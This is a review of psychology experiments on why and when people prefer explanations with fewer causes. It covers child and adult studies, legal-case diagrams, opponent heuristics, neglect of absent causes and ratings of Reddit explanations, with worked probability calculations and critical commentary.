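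There are two reasons for caution about the adult results. First, "a blue chip" can mean a blue chip and nothing else, and on that reading it was only a third as probable as a red and a green chip even in the 1:1 condition. That could explain why adults named it so rarely. Second, the red chip matched the red bulb and the green chip matched the green fan, so some adults may have been matching colours. Bonawitz and Lombrozo removed this matching in their second experiment, but they tested only children there.

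### Explaining before predicting

Walker, Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of explaining on children's preference for simpler hypotheses*, asked whether explaining leads children to favour explanations with fewer causes. They showed 180 children aged four to six a picture of a garden with two sick carrots. Both carrots grew in red soil, but one was beside a broken sprinkler and the other was under a shady tree. The soil could have made both carrots sick, or one could have lacked water and the other light.

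Half of the children had to explain why the carrots were sick, and the rest only had to say whether the carrots were healthy or sick. All the children then predicted the health of four carrots in a second garden, where the sprinkler and the tree stood in brown soil. A child who blamed the soil would score 4, a child who blamed the sprinkler and the tree would score 0, and a child who guessed would score 2 on average.

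Explaining made a difference only at age five, when children who explained scored 2.8 and those who only reported scored 1.8. Six-year-olds scored nearly 3 in both groups, and four-year-olds slightly under 2 in both. The evidence that the effect changes with age is weak, since the statistical test for it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.055).

The prompt seems to have worked mainly by making children less likely to rely on the two-cause answer. Ten of the 30 five-year-olds who reported made all four predictions according to the sprinkler and the tree, compared with one of the 30 who explained. Lack of water and light are familiar reasons for a plant to do badly, but few children can have had views about red soil. Walker and colleagues think that explaining helped the five-year-olds look past the obvious causes. The effect didn't depend on finding the simple explanation, since only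 37% of those who explained mentioned the soil, and the rest made similar predictions to those who did.

Breadth could also explain the result. A child who considered only one cause at a time would prefer the soil to the sprinkler because the soil explains both carrots. Because the children had no information about how common each cause was, the experiment can't show whether explaining made their judgments better or worse.

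### Causes that work together and causes that work alone

In all the problems so far, the simpler explanation is a single cause of two or more effects. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2019) tested whether people still prefer one cause when the causes and effects are connected differently. They gave each of 544 adults a simple and a complex explanation with one of three causal structures.

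The preference for one cause was strongest in the familiar structure, where the rival explanation needs a separate cause for each of two effects. It was modest when the rival's two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, as a gas leak and a spark produce an explosion. People preferred the two-cause explanation when either cause alone would have been enough to produce the effect, as drought or grubs might each turn a lawn brown.

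The prior probabilities can't explain this reversal, because they normally favour one cause over two. But a second cause may make the effect more likely. Suppose drought and grubs each have an independent 50% chance of turning a lawn brown. A lawn with both has a 75% chance of turning brown. When the effect requires both causes, the second doesn't provide another way for it to occur.

Consistent with this account, when Liquin and Lombrozo told participants that the explanations had equal base rates and likelihoods, the preference for simplicity weakened and the preference for complexity sometimes reversed. Without those figures, participants may have been using the number of causes to guess both.

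In an economics experiment, Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) had people choose between competing causal interpretations and found that preferences for more complex models were more common than preferences for simpler ones.

### Equal odds and a lesson in simplicity

*Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, from Neuroscience News, describes seven experiments with 2,820 people in which probabilities had a similar effect. Participants preferred simple causes when they had no statistics about how common or reliable the causes were. When they had statistics, the preference often shrank and reversed.

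Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, gave people the prior probability of the whole explanation, so they did not have to multiply the probabilities of separate diseases. The participants, 221 students at Nagoya University, read about four patients and estimated from 0 to 100% how likely it was that each had the suggested disease or pair of diseases, rather than choosing between explanations. Each student saw the same prior of 10, 20 or 30% for every patient, whether the explanation named one disease or two. Under these conditions, the number of diseases had no detectable effect on the estimates, but breadth had a large effect, with students giving higher estimates to explanations that covered more of the symptoms.

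The researchers then repeated the study with 211 other students, who first read a short text about explanations. It defined simplicity as using fewer causes for a given number of events, without describing simplicity as good. This time simplicity did affect the estimates, but only slightly, and the effect was not statistically significant in one of the study's three versions. Their measure of effect size, which is roughly the share of variation that a factor accounts for, was between 1% and 3% for simplicity and between 7% and 30% for breadth.

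Shimojo and colleagues conclude that the first group didn't know about simplicity as a standard, and that drawing people's attention to it can help them estimate probabilities correctly. The second claim is hard to accept. One disease and two diseases had the same stated prior, so the number of diseases gave no further information about probability, and students who took it into account were moving away from the right answer. The paragraph of instruction produced a small simplicity bias, perhaps partly because students assumed the researchers had taught them about simplicity so that they would use it.

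### Drawing the case

Jurors often hear one side blame a single cause and the other blame several. In *The role of causal models in evaluating simple and complex legal explanations*, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2021) presented 214 people with the case of a mother accused of killing her infant son. The child had bruises, a torn frenulum (the tissue under the tongue) and blood in the lungs. The prosecution said smothering caused all three. The defence blamed the autopsy for the bruises, resuscitation attempts for the tear, and a natural condition for the blood.

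Of the people who only read the case, 60% thought the defence had the better explanation, even though it needed three causes and the prosecution's needed only one. Their most common reason was doubt about how a proposed cause could have produced an injury. Others liked the defence's account because it was more specific to the evidence.

Another group learned to draw causal diagrams, with circles for causes and effects and arrows between them, and drew both sides' accounts before deciding. Of this group, 60% chose the prosecution's single cause. The number of people who cited both fewer causes and greater probability as their reason rose from 9 to 39. A second study, also with 214 people, presented the two sides' accounts one injury at a time. The prosecution's account was chosen by 39% of those who only read the case and 65% of those who drew it.

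Preferences also varied with how people drew the case. Some made a separate diagram for each injury, so smothering appeared three times. In the second study, 72% of these people preferred the defence. Most of those who put everything in one diagram, or used one diagram for each side, preferred the prosecution. However, people chose how to draw the case, so their diagrams may have reflected an opinion they already held.

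In *Drawing conclusions*, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2023) found that drawing shifted people towards the simple account whichever side put it forward, so the effect isn't just sympathy for prosecutors. In the 2021 studies, though, the people who drew had also been trained and had spent longer on the case, and Liefgreen and Lagnado acknowledge that this extra engagement could have changed participants' minds.

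The results also do not show that drawing improves judgment. Liefgreen and Lagnado argue that one cause is probably more likely than three when other things are equal, but they may be far from equal in this case. Few mothers smother their children, while an infant who died in these circumstances very likely had both a resuscitation attempt and an autopsy. Nobody can say which group came closer to the truth without figures for each cause.

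### Where the preference holds

The table sorts the conditions by what happened to the preference for fewer causes. For Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments, this means fewer unexplained causes.

| Preference | Condition | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | One cause accounts for two separate effects | Liquin and Lombrozo |
| Strong | One unexplained cause lies behind two others | Pacer and Lombrozo |
| Moderate | Young children judge equally probable explanations | Bonawitz and Lombrozo |
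| Moderate | Five-year-olds explain before they predict | Walker and colleagues |
| Moderate | Adults draw the competing accounts first | Liefgreen and Lagnado |
| Weak | The rival's two causes must act together on one effect | Liquin and Lombrozo |
| Weak | Stated priors are equal, after a lesson on simplicity | Shimojo and colleagues |
| Absent | Stated priors are equal, with no lesson | Shimojo and colleagues |
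| Absent | An extra cause leaves the number of unexplained causes unchanged | Pacer and Lombrozo |
| Absent | Adults know how many chips of each kind are in the bag | Bonawitz and Lombrozo |
| Reversed | Either of the rival's two causes would be enough | Liquin and Lombrozo |
| Reversed | Adults read a legal case without drawing it | Liefgreen and Lagnado |

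## Experiments on why people favour fewer causes

Psychologists have tested four main ideas about why people favour fewer causes. People may use the number of causes to guess probabilities they don't know. They may take simplicity itself as a sign of truth. They may overlook the causes that an explanation rules out. Or they may judge explanations as they judge methods for getting something done, and prefer those that use fewer ingredients. Any account also has to explain when the preference disappears or reverses.

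### Opposite guesses about the prior and the fit

Bayes' rule requires a prior and a likelihood, and people often know neither. Johnson and colleagues propose that people guess both from the number of causes. Fewer causes suggest a higher prior, because fewer things have to have happened, but a lower likelihood, because there are fewer chances to produce the facts. They call these rules of thumb "opponent heuristics".

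A patient who is sneezing and has a stomach ache might have a cold, or might have both allergies and a stomach virus. Colds are more common than that combination, but few people with a cold have both symptoms, whereas many people with allergies and a stomach virus would. One illness therefore has the higher prior probability, but two illnesses fit the symptoms better. The proposal is that people assume the same pattern even when they know nothing about the causes.

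Study 1 tested this by giving 71 people a story about elves, who sometimes get feverish muffets or wrinkled ears. A Yewlie infection can cause either symptom, Hepz's disease can cause the first and Aeona's syndrome can cause the second. The story gave no figures. Some participants said which elf they would be more likely to pick at random, one with only a Yewlie infection or one with both of the other diseases. The rest said which of these two elves would be more likely to develop both symptoms. Participants answered on a scale from −5 (the elf with one disease) to 5 (the elf with two).

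The average answer about the random pick, which measures the prior, was −2.19, favouring one disease. The average answer about the symptoms, which measures the likelihood, was 1.41, favouring two. The effect size (d, the average divided by the standard deviation of the answers) was 1.23 for the prior and 0.60 for the likelihood. In a repeat, 173 people rated the two explanations on separate scales. The pattern was the same, but the likelihood effect was small (7.5 out of 10 for two diseases and 7.1 for one).

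### When causes work only some of the time

In Lombrozo's alien problem, the diseases always produce their symptoms, so participants do not have to estimate how likely the symptoms are under each explanation. If Johnson and colleagues are right, nothing then counteracts the rule that favours few causes, and the preference for one disease should weaken when the diseases produce their symptoms less reliably.

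In Study 2, 66 people judged four versions of the problem. In one, the diseases always caused their symptoms. In another, the two narrow diseases each caused their symptom 90% of the time, and the single disease caused both symptoms 80% of the time. Both symptoms were about equally likely under either explanation, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. The corresponding figures were 80% and 65% in the third version, and 70% and 50% in the fourth. On the same scale from −5 to 5, the average answer was −3.8 when the diseases always caused their symptoms, −3.0 in the 90% version and −2.5 in the other two. People still clearly preferred one disease, but less strongly when the causes were uncertain.

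Participants might have just compared the printed numbers, since 90% looks better than 80%. Johnson and colleagues reply that the gap between the printed numbers keeps growing from one version to the next, while the preference stopped weakening between the last two versions. This reply is only partly convincing, because the gap grows by ten points at the first step and by five at each of the next two, so comparing the numbers would also weaken the preference most at the first step. The preference weakened by 0.8, then 0.5, then hardly at all, and only the last of these changes is evidence against the idea that participants compared the numbers.

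Study 3 replaced the numbers with the words "always" and "sometimes". Participants divided 100% between explanations with one, two and three diseases. Those who read "always" gave the single disease 68% on average, and those who read "sometimes" gave it 63%. As a yardstick, Johnson and colleagues supposed that each added disease multiplies the probability by the same factor p, so that

p + p² + p³ = 1

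which gives 54%, 30% and 16%. Both groups favoured one disease by more than this, and the "always" group strayed further from the yardstick overall. The difference between the groups was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and it rests on 99 people, after 60 others failed memory checks or gave percentages that did not add up. On the other hand, it ran against the arithmetic. If "sometimes" means 90% for every disease, one disease produces all the symptoms 90% of the time and three diseases do so only 73% of the time, so uncertainty should have helped the single disease.

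Two supplementary experiments fit the theory less well. In one, 415 people rated the single disease at 77% when causes were certain and 71% when they were not, but rated the pair at about 50% either way. The pair's rating might have been expected to rise if uncertainty leads people to think the pair fits better. In the other, each participant judged three problems. The diseases always produced their effects in one problem, did so an exact percentage of the time in another, and did so in "many, but not all" cases in the third. People favoured one disease more strongly in the vague problem than in the one with exact percentages, even though vague wording leaves the most room for guessing about fit. Johnson and colleagues point out that the vague wording makes the pair objectively less probable, for the same reason as "sometimes" does, and think that this outweighed the guess about fit.

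### Ultraviolet waves and volleyball teams

People also expect some subjects to be more complicated than others. In Studies 4 and 5, Johnson and colleagues used twelve cases with the same structure as the elf problem. One asked why ultraviolet waves from the Arctic show two irregularities. Another asked why a volleyball team has two strengths, which might come from "collective flourishing" alone or from mutual trust and precise leadership together. In Study 4, 174 people judged either the priors or the likelihoods. In Study 5, 390 people judged which explanation was most likely when the causes either always worked or worked 80% to 90% of the time.

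| Subject | Prior | Likelihood | Most likely explanation, certain causes | Most likely explanation, uncertain causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | −1.11 | 0.10 | −2.76 | −2.15 |
| Biological | −0.90 | 0.29 | −2.59 | −2.15 |
| Artefacts | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Social | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.81 | −1.22 |

Negative numbers favour one cause and positive numbers favour two. The preference for one cause weakens steadily from physical to social events. Johnson and colleagues asked 73 other people whether such events usually have one cause or several. A clear majority chose "several" for social events, but people were almost evenly divided on physical events. If people are right about this, it is sensible for them to have a weaker preference for one cause in social cases.

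For social cases, shown in the bottom row, people gave one cause no advantage in the prior and thought that two causes fitted better. Under Bayes' rule, those two judgments imply a preference for two causes, but the people in Study 5 preferred one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the exact percentages in Study 5 discouraged people from using complexity to guess the fit. Another possibility is that simplicity affects the final judgment through something other than the prior or the likelihood.

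### Simplicity as a direct cue

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo looked for such a route in the same 2022 paper that compared ratings of probability with ratings of satisfaction. They first gave 233 people the alien problem without any numbers. Participants rated each explanation for either probability or satisfaction, then estimated its prior and likelihood, all on 100-point scales.

People favoured the single disease over the pair by 36 points. They also gave it a higher prior (33% against 23%) and a higher likelihood (81% against 66%), so part of its lead could have come from those estimates. After the researchers used a statistical model to remove that part, a lead of 27 points remained, and it was about the same for probability and for satisfaction.

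Participants in the second experiment read the priors and likelihoods as percentages, and each person saw the figures that one participant in the first had given. With these figures taken into account, the single disease was still rated 13 points more probable than two diseases, about half the earlier difference. It was also rated 24 points more satisfying, which was not significantly less than before. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo conclude that people use simplicity as a substitute for calculation and rely on it less when part of the calculation has been done for them. Satisfaction must depend partly on something else, such as the pleasure or ease of thinking about one disease rather than two.

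Some of the leftover advantage in probability may come from the statistical method. The model adds up the contributions of an explanation's prior and likelihood, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies them and compares the product with the rival's. On the average figures, the odds in favour of the single disease are

(33 × 81) / (23 × 66) ≈ 1.8

If exactly one of these two explanations is true, the single disease has a probability of about 64% and the pair about 36%, a gap of 28 points. The people who saw the figures and rated probability put the two only 21 points apart. Averages are a rough guide because the figures varied greatly between participants, but a group with no simplicity bias might have produced a gap of this size. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo also tried a model in which the prior and the likelihood could interact, and the result barely changed, but that model also scores each explanation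 without using the other's figures.

### Why the two teams disagree about fit

The two sets of experiments contradict each other in one respect. Johnson and colleagues found that people expect two diseases to produce the symptoms more reliably than one. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo used nearly the same story and question and found the reverse.

The *Supplementary materials for “Simplicity as a Cue to Probability”* describe an experiment in which 571 people read the problem in either Johnson's wording or the other team's newer wording. The experiment reproduced both teams' results. The pair of diseases had a better fit by 6 points with Johnson's wording, while the single disease had a better fit by 7 points with the newer wording.

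The proposed reason is that people make different assumptions about whether symptoms go together. Suppose each symptom has an 80% chance of appearing. If two diseases produce them independently, both appear 80% × 80% = 64% of the time. If one disease produces both, a severe case may cause both and a mild case neither, so both appear more than 64% of the time. To check this, the researchers asked participants to imagine two aliens with the same illness, only one of whom had sore minttels, and to say which was more likely to have purple spots. Participants thought the symptoms went together more when one disease caused them than when two did, and the difference was about twice as large with the newer wording.

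That explains why the single disease did better with the newer wording, but not why it lost with Johnson's. Even with Johnson's wording, people thought the symptoms went together slightly more under one disease, which should have given it a small advantage. According to the supplement, people may therefore really use complexity as a sign of good fit, but other assumptions can easily outweigh it. The correlation between people's assumptions about the symptoms and their judgments of fit was also weak, at 0.15.

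Nobody knows which change in wording reversed the result. Johnson's version described the single disease's two symptoms in separate sentences, and the newer version put them in one, which may have made them sound like a unit. The newer version also stated that neither narrow disease ever causes the other's symptom. Readers of Johnson's version could have supposed that either disease might cause both symptoms, which would make two diseases more likely to produce both. If changes this small can reverse the result, people probably have no fixed rule linking the number of causes to how well an explanation fits the evidence.

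### Forgetting what an explanation rules out

In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo propose that people treat exclusive ("atheist") explanations, which rule out the other possible causes, as if they were non-exclusive ("agnostic") ones, which leave open whether those causes are present. On this view, people consider the causes that are present and forget those that are supposed to be absent.

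One of their examples is an old museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs always cause both problems, worn gears always cause slow running, and a winding malfunction always causes skipping. The faults are independent. If each occurs in 20% of clocks, the non-exclusive explanations have these priors:

P(plugs) = 0.2

P(gears and winding) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The exclusive explanations also need the absences:

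P(plugs, no gears, no winding) = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128

P(gears and winding, no plugs) = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032

The single fault is more likely by 5 to 1 on one reading and by 4 to 1 on the other, so the choice of reading makes little difference. But if each fault occurs in 80% of clocks, the readings disagree. The single fault is still more likely, by 5 to 4, if the explanations are non-exclusive, but less likely, by 4 to 1, if they are exclusive. This is because few clocks then lack any given fault, and "spring-plugs alone" requires a clock to lack two.

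The same calculation applies to the base rates with which Lombrozo made the single disease least probable. Of the 750 aliens, 50 had the single disease, 610 had one of the other two diseases, and 620 had the other. The table compares the two cases.

| Base rates | Reading | One cause | Two causes | Odds (one : two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, 20% each | Non-exclusive | 20% | 4% | 5:1 |
| Clock, 20% each | Exclusive | 12.8% | 3.2% | 4:1 |
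| Clock, 80% each | Non-exclusive | 80% | 64% | 5:4 |
| Clock, 80% each | Exclusive | 3.2% | 12.8% | 1:4 |
| Lombrozo's least favourable set | Non-exclusive | 6.7% | 67.2% | 1:10 |
| Lombrozo's least favourable set | Exclusive | 0.2% | 62.8% | about 1:290 |

On the exclusive reading, fewer than 2 of the 750 aliens would have the single disease and neither of the others, while about 471 would have just the other two. The 39% of students who chose the single disease would then have chosen a far less probable explanation. Most of them probably weren't making this comparison, since the options didn't mention absent diseases. But overlooking the absences can't explain their mistake, because the pair was ten times more probable even with the absences left out. Ignoring absences leads people to wrongly prefer one cause only where the non-exclusive odds favour that cause, as they do for the clocks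 with common faults.

### Making absences matter

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested their idea in three studies with 982 people. All three studies used exclusive explanations, which ruled out the other causes, such as "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)". People who took the absent causes into account should have favoured one cause when causes were rare, and favoured two causes just as strongly when causes were common.

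In Study 1, 291 people rated explanations for the clock's problems on a scale that ran five points in each direction. They favoured the single fault by 1.8 points when faults were rare and by 1.1 when faults were common, so the preference weakened but did not reverse. Of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could classify, 43% always favoured one cause and only 14% switched as they should have. The bias persisted in a follow-up study that listed all eight combinations of present and absent faults, so that participants could see "spring-plugs alone" beside "spring-plugs and worn gears".

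In Study 2, the researchers varied whether an explanation depended on other possible causes being absent. A factory has three machines that sometimes need oil. In one version, machine A takes 4 ounces, B and C take 2 each, and exactly 4 ounces are missing from the store. Refilling A explains this only if nobody refilled B or C. In the other version, A takes both mineral and synthetic oil, B takes mineral, C takes synthetic, and somebody has used both kinds. Refilling A explains this whether or not anyone also refilled B or C.

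When the machines needed oil on 80% of days, people favoured machine A by 1.7 points if the absences made no difference and by 0.7 points if they did. When the absences mattered, the share who favoured the same machine at both frequencies fell from 63% to 52%, and the share who correctly switched rose from 16% to 34%. When participants wrote their own explanations, 23% mentioned an absence in the version where it mattered, compared with 4% in the version where it didn't.

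In Study 3, some participants read about machines that were either on or off. Others read about machines that were always running, in either high-power or low-power mode, which replaced the absence of a cause ("off") with a state that also used electricity. With the on/off machines, people leaned towards the two-machine explanation when being on was common, but less strongly than they favoured one machine when being on was rare. With the two power modes, the preference reversed completely, from favouring one high-power machine by 2.2 points when high power was rare to favouring two by 1.9 points when it was common.

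The reversal shows that the participants could handle the probabilities and didn't simply assume that causes are always rare. It is weaker evidence that people neglect absences than it first appears, because once every machine is doing something, both explanations describe three machines in three states and are equally simple. Someone who merely counted causes, or who found shorter explanations easier to think about, would also have lost the bias. Study 2 is the better test, because the number of machines that each explanation names as refilled stayed the same. The improvement in that study was modest, and even where absences mattered, more people ignored them than took them into account.

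The idea also fails to account for Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments with Hummel's disease, which could cause two other diseases. The rival explanation, which had two unexplained causes, was that Treda had those two diseases but not Hummel's. Anyone who forgot the absence of Hummel's would be left with "Treda has the two diseases", which is true of every alien in question, including those with Hummel's. Forgetting should therefore have made that explanation more popular, but most people chose Hummel's. In *Simplicity and Probability in Human Judgment*, Brooke-Wilson, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) account for those experiments differently, with a model of the main results in which one form of the preference follows from probability alone.

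### Explaining a purple fly and making one

Claudia Sehl, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman suspected that the preference for fewer causes has little to do with explanation itself. In seven experiments reported by Neuroscience News, they asked each participant to choose either the most appealing explanation of an outcome or the most appealing way to bring it about.

*Brain Lessons*, an article by Rost for trial lawyers, describes some of the experimental materials. Participants were told that Gozo flies are grey but turn purple if they eat both alion and balion, or if they eat calion. Some participants had to explain why a certain fly was purple, while others had to say how they would turn a fly purple. If people like simple explanations because they like efficient methods, both groups should choose calion, and the groups did show similar preferences. In the University of Waterloo's *Simplicity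 is key to understanding and achieving goals*, Sehl said that for both purposes "using fewer causes seems both faster and more effective".

The two judgments also changed together when the experimenters added statistics. In one problem, smooth grey rocks turn purple 90% of the time if they meet one molecule and turn rough 90% of the time if they meet another, while a third molecule makes them both purple and rough 65% of the time. According to Rost, people were more willing to choose two causes, both as an explanation and as a method, when the percentages favoured them.

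Someone who wants to make a rock purple and rough does best with two molecules, which together work about 81% of the time if their effects are independent. But two molecules may not be the best explanation of a rock that is already purple and rough, because that also depends on how often rocks meet each molecule. If one rock in five meets each of them, the prior odds favour the single molecule by 5 to 1 or 4 to 1, as with the clocks. The single molecule produces both effects less reliably (65% of the time against 81%), but this lowers the odds only to about 4 to 1 or 3 to 1. People who judge an explanation as they would a method for producing the result will tend to give reliability too much weight and frequency too little.

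However, the University of Waterloo reports that people did find common causes more appealing, both as explanations and as methods. How common calion is in nature does not affect whether it turns a fly purple, so the influence of frequency on the choice of method suggests that people choose explanations and methods in a similar way. They may also have assumed that a rare substance is hard to obtain.

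A habit of choosing whatever has fewer parts, or whatever is easier to read, could produce both the preference for efficient methods and the preference for simple explanations, so similar answers don't show that the first shaped the second. The question also asked what was most "appealing", so a participant could have chosen calion without thinking it the more probable cause.

### Telling the accounts apart

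These ideas mostly concern different steps in a judgment, so more than one may be true. People could guess a high prior for one disease partly because they forget to subtract the cases in which other diseases are also present. They could then give the simpler explanation extra weight when they combine the prior with the fit. A preference for efficiency might explain why the supplied figures reduced the effect of simplicity on probability ratings much more than on satisfaction ratings.

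Studies conflict on whether people's priors are biased towards simple explanations. Johnson and colleagues and Vrantsidis and Lombrozo both found that people give simple explanations higher priors, but their participants did not know how common the diseases were, so this was a reasonable guess and not necessarily a bias. *Inside Ockham's Razor* did supply frequencies, and its participants still set the prior for a single cause too high when causes were common. The preprint *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* instead found that errors in people's priors favour the complex explanation.

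The same preprint raises a more basic doubt about whether the number of causes matters at all. The bias in its experiments disappeared when the complex explanation was easier to follow, and also after people had seen several similar problems. If people were using the number of causes as a cue to probability, familiarity with the task should not have removed the bias, unless practice also taught them to calculate the probabilities. A preference for whatever is easier to think about fits both results, and would also fit the lasting effect of simplicity on satisfaction.

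Whether people use simplicity to save mental effort is a separate question from whether they like efficient causes. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* found that participants relied on simplicity more when they aimed for accuracy, and that they generally combined it with the probabilities instead of using it to avoid them. This doesn't refute Sehl and her colleagues, whose participants judged how efficiently a cause produces its effect.

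Testing exclusive explanations with the base rates from Lombrozo that least favour the single cause would help to separate the neglect of absences from the other accounts. At those rates, two causes are far more probable whether or not people consider the absences, so people who merely forget the absences should choose the pair. If many still chose the single cause, they would have to have another reason, such as its simplicity or the ease of thinking about it.

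Testing the efficiency account requires a case in which the best explanation is not the best method. For example, calion could be plentiful in the flies' natural diet but very expensive to buy. Someone who wants to produce a purple fly should then hesitate to use it, but someone explaining a purple fly found in the wild has no reason to care about the price. If the price also made people less likely to choose calion as an explanation, they would be judging explanations as if they were methods. If it affected only their choice of method, the similar answers in the original experiments would need another explanation.

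## Ratings of explanations taken from everyday life

Most of the experiments so far used invented diseases, machines and flies, with explanations about a line long. People had little to judge by except the number of causes and sometimes a few percentages. Zemla, Sloman, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2017) instead collected explanations that people had written for one another and asked readers to rate how good the explanations were. Readers preferred explanations with more causes.

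### Twenty-four answers from a Reddit forum

The explanations came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask questions and others answer in plain language. The researchers picked eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy, such as why college tuition has gone up and why doctors sometimes catch Ebola from their patients. For each question, they chose three answers that gave different mechanisms or evidence.

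Each of 235 American adults read one question and an answer to it, and about ten people read each answer. They rated how far they agreed that the answer was a "good explanation", then rated it on 20 other points, including how complex it was and whether it had gaps. The researchers also drew a causal diagram of each answer and counted its unexplained causes. Pacer and Lombrozo had used the same count, and their participants preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes.

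The table shows how strongly several features correlated with average quality, after allowing for differences between the questions. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, 0 would mean no relation, and a negative number means that quality tended to fall as the feature increased.

| Feature of the explanation | How measured | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Its parts fit together (internal coherence) | Readers' ratings | 0.82 |
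| It is well articulated | Readers' ratings | 0.79 |
| Number of unexplained causes | Researchers' diagrams | 0.64 |
| Number of words | Word count | 0.60 |
| Complexity | Readers' ratings | 0.49 |
| It fits what the reader already knows | Readers' ratings | 0.47 |
| Average number of steps from cause to outcome | Researchers' diagrams | 0.08 |
| It has gaps | Readers' ratings | −0.65 |

Zemla and colleagues had expected complexity to lower an explanation's ratings. One possible reason it did not is that answers with more causes also explain more, but the correlation for unexplained causes barely changed (0.63) when the researchers controlled for how much each answer explained.

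The result for rated complexity is less certain. With only 24 answers, a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75, and it was not significant after a strict correction for testing 20 features. The correlations for coherence, articulation and gaps remained significant, but readers rated these features just after saying whether the explanation was good, and people who like an explanation tend to rate it more favorably on everything. The counts of causes and words avoid that problem because they didn't come from the readers.

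### Length, articulation and gaps

Explanations with more causes tend to be longer, so the researchers analyzed the number of causes and length together. Each still predicted quality, with correlations of about 0.5. When the researchers added readers' ratings of articulation, the correlation for length fell to 0.26, which chance could easily produce with so few explanations. So there was no clear sign that readers preferred longer explanations among those that seemed equally well expressed.

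Length may still matter, because longer answers struck readers as better articulated (a correlation of 0.64). If extra words make an answer seem more articulate and therefore better, controlling for articulation hides part of the effect of length. But people who explain things well may just write more, in which case padding a poor answer wouldn't improve its rating. The correlations are consistent with either possibility. Controlling for articulation also reduced the figure for unexplained causes to 0.43, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

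Readers disliked explanations with gaps. For example, "Leaves change colour in autumn because their chlorophyll breaks down" is true, but it doesn't explain why the chlorophyll breaks down. Readers liked answers with more separate causes, but the number of steps between cause and outcome had almost no relation to quality. This second result agrees with those of Pacer and Lombrozo, whose participants were indifferent to an extra link that left the number of unexplained causes unchanged.

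### Two answers joined together

Answers on a forum differ in many ways, so Zemla and colleagues ran a second experiment with 90 people and six questions. For each question they prepared two explanations, A and B, that had different mechanisms but similar length and detail, and combined them to make a third. One question was why China's population wasn't shrinking after 35 years of the one-child policy. Explanation A was that the rule exempted ethnic minorities and rural families. Explanation B was that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could afford the fine for breaking the rule. Each participant read one of the three versions for each question, so 30 people read each version.

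The joined version had the highest average rating for all six questions. Its lead over the higher-rated of its two parts was statistically significant for three questions, nearly significant for a fourth, and not significant for the two about plague and vaccines. Of the 90 participants, 75 rated the joined explanations higher on average than the single ones.

No joined explanation was rated lower for being too complex. Before reading each answer, participants said how many reasons a good one should give, on a scale from 1 ("only one") to 7 ("many"). The averages for the six questions ranged from 3.8 to 5.7. When participants later rated how many mechanisms the explanations contained, most joined explanations scored above what they had said a good answer needed, yet they still preferred them. This is a weak test of whether people dislike too much complexity, though. The joined answer about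 China gives four reasons, which few readers would find overwhelming, and participants might have responded differently to an answer with twenty.

Joining two explanations also roughly doubles the number of words. Zemla and colleagues describe the number of mechanisms as the only difference between the versions, but for every question, participants also rated the joined explanations as more detailed. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a preference for more causes from a preference for more text. Zemla and colleagues returned to this problem in experiments published in 2023.

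### Wanting the outcome to seem inevitable

Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want an explanation to make the outcome seem inevitable. Adding a second cause can help when each cause only sometimes produces the outcome, as with the drought and the grubs that might each turn a lawn brown. It can't help in Lombrozo's alien problem, where the diseases always produce their symptoms. Bob Rehder, commenting in the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, finds this an intriguing way to reconcile the two sets of results, but notes that the experiments differ in many other ways.

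An extra cause can raise the likelihood, but it also adds something that could be false. If the two parts of the joined answer are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 49%. Someone who considers only the likelihood will favor adding nearly any cause, however doubtful.

Zemla and colleagues didn't ask readers how likely each explanation made the outcome, so their account of the preference for more causes is a conjecture. If it is right, the preference should disappear when the simpler explanation makes the outcome just as likely.

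Barbara Koslowski offers a simpler explanation in the Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*: people may have learned that events like these usually have several causes. Participants' ratings before reading fit this well, since they already expected a good answer to contain several reasons. On Koslowski's account, readers find a single cause for rising tuition incomplete because they know something about how prices rise, and they are probably right. An experimenter could test between the two accounts by using an event that people believe has only one cause, which often fails to produce it. A second cause should still appeal to readers who want inevitability, but not to those who rely on what they have learned about such events.

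Ulrike Hahn, in the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, compares explaining with arguing and notes that several arguments may make a stronger case than one, both psychologically and by the standards of good reasoning. That is true when the conclusion is in doubt, as when a politician explains how a new policy would work. But participants in these experiments already accepted that China's population was growing, so the extra reasons weren't needed to establish it, and each added a claim that could be false.

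### Rating an explanation and choosing between rivals

The preference for joined explanations doesn't contradict Lombrozo's finding that people prefer one disease to two. Her participants had to choose between rival explanations, but a joined explanation is not a rival to its parts. A reader who thinks the exemptions explain China's growth can accept everything in explanation A and still rate the joined version higher because it adds longer lives and fines. This higher rating isn't a conjunction fallacy either, because participants rated how good the explanation was, not how probable it was.

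Readers also didn't have to pick the true explanation. Explanation B relied on a fall in China's death rate, but Zemla and colleagues cite World Bank figures showing that the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. (People can live longer while the death rate rises, because an older population has more deaths per thousand.) The China question was one of the three for which the joined version scored significantly higher than either part, so readers preferred an explanation that relied on a false claim to a shorter one that left it out. Zemla and colleagues suspect that people assume a cause is real when they aren't judging whether it is.

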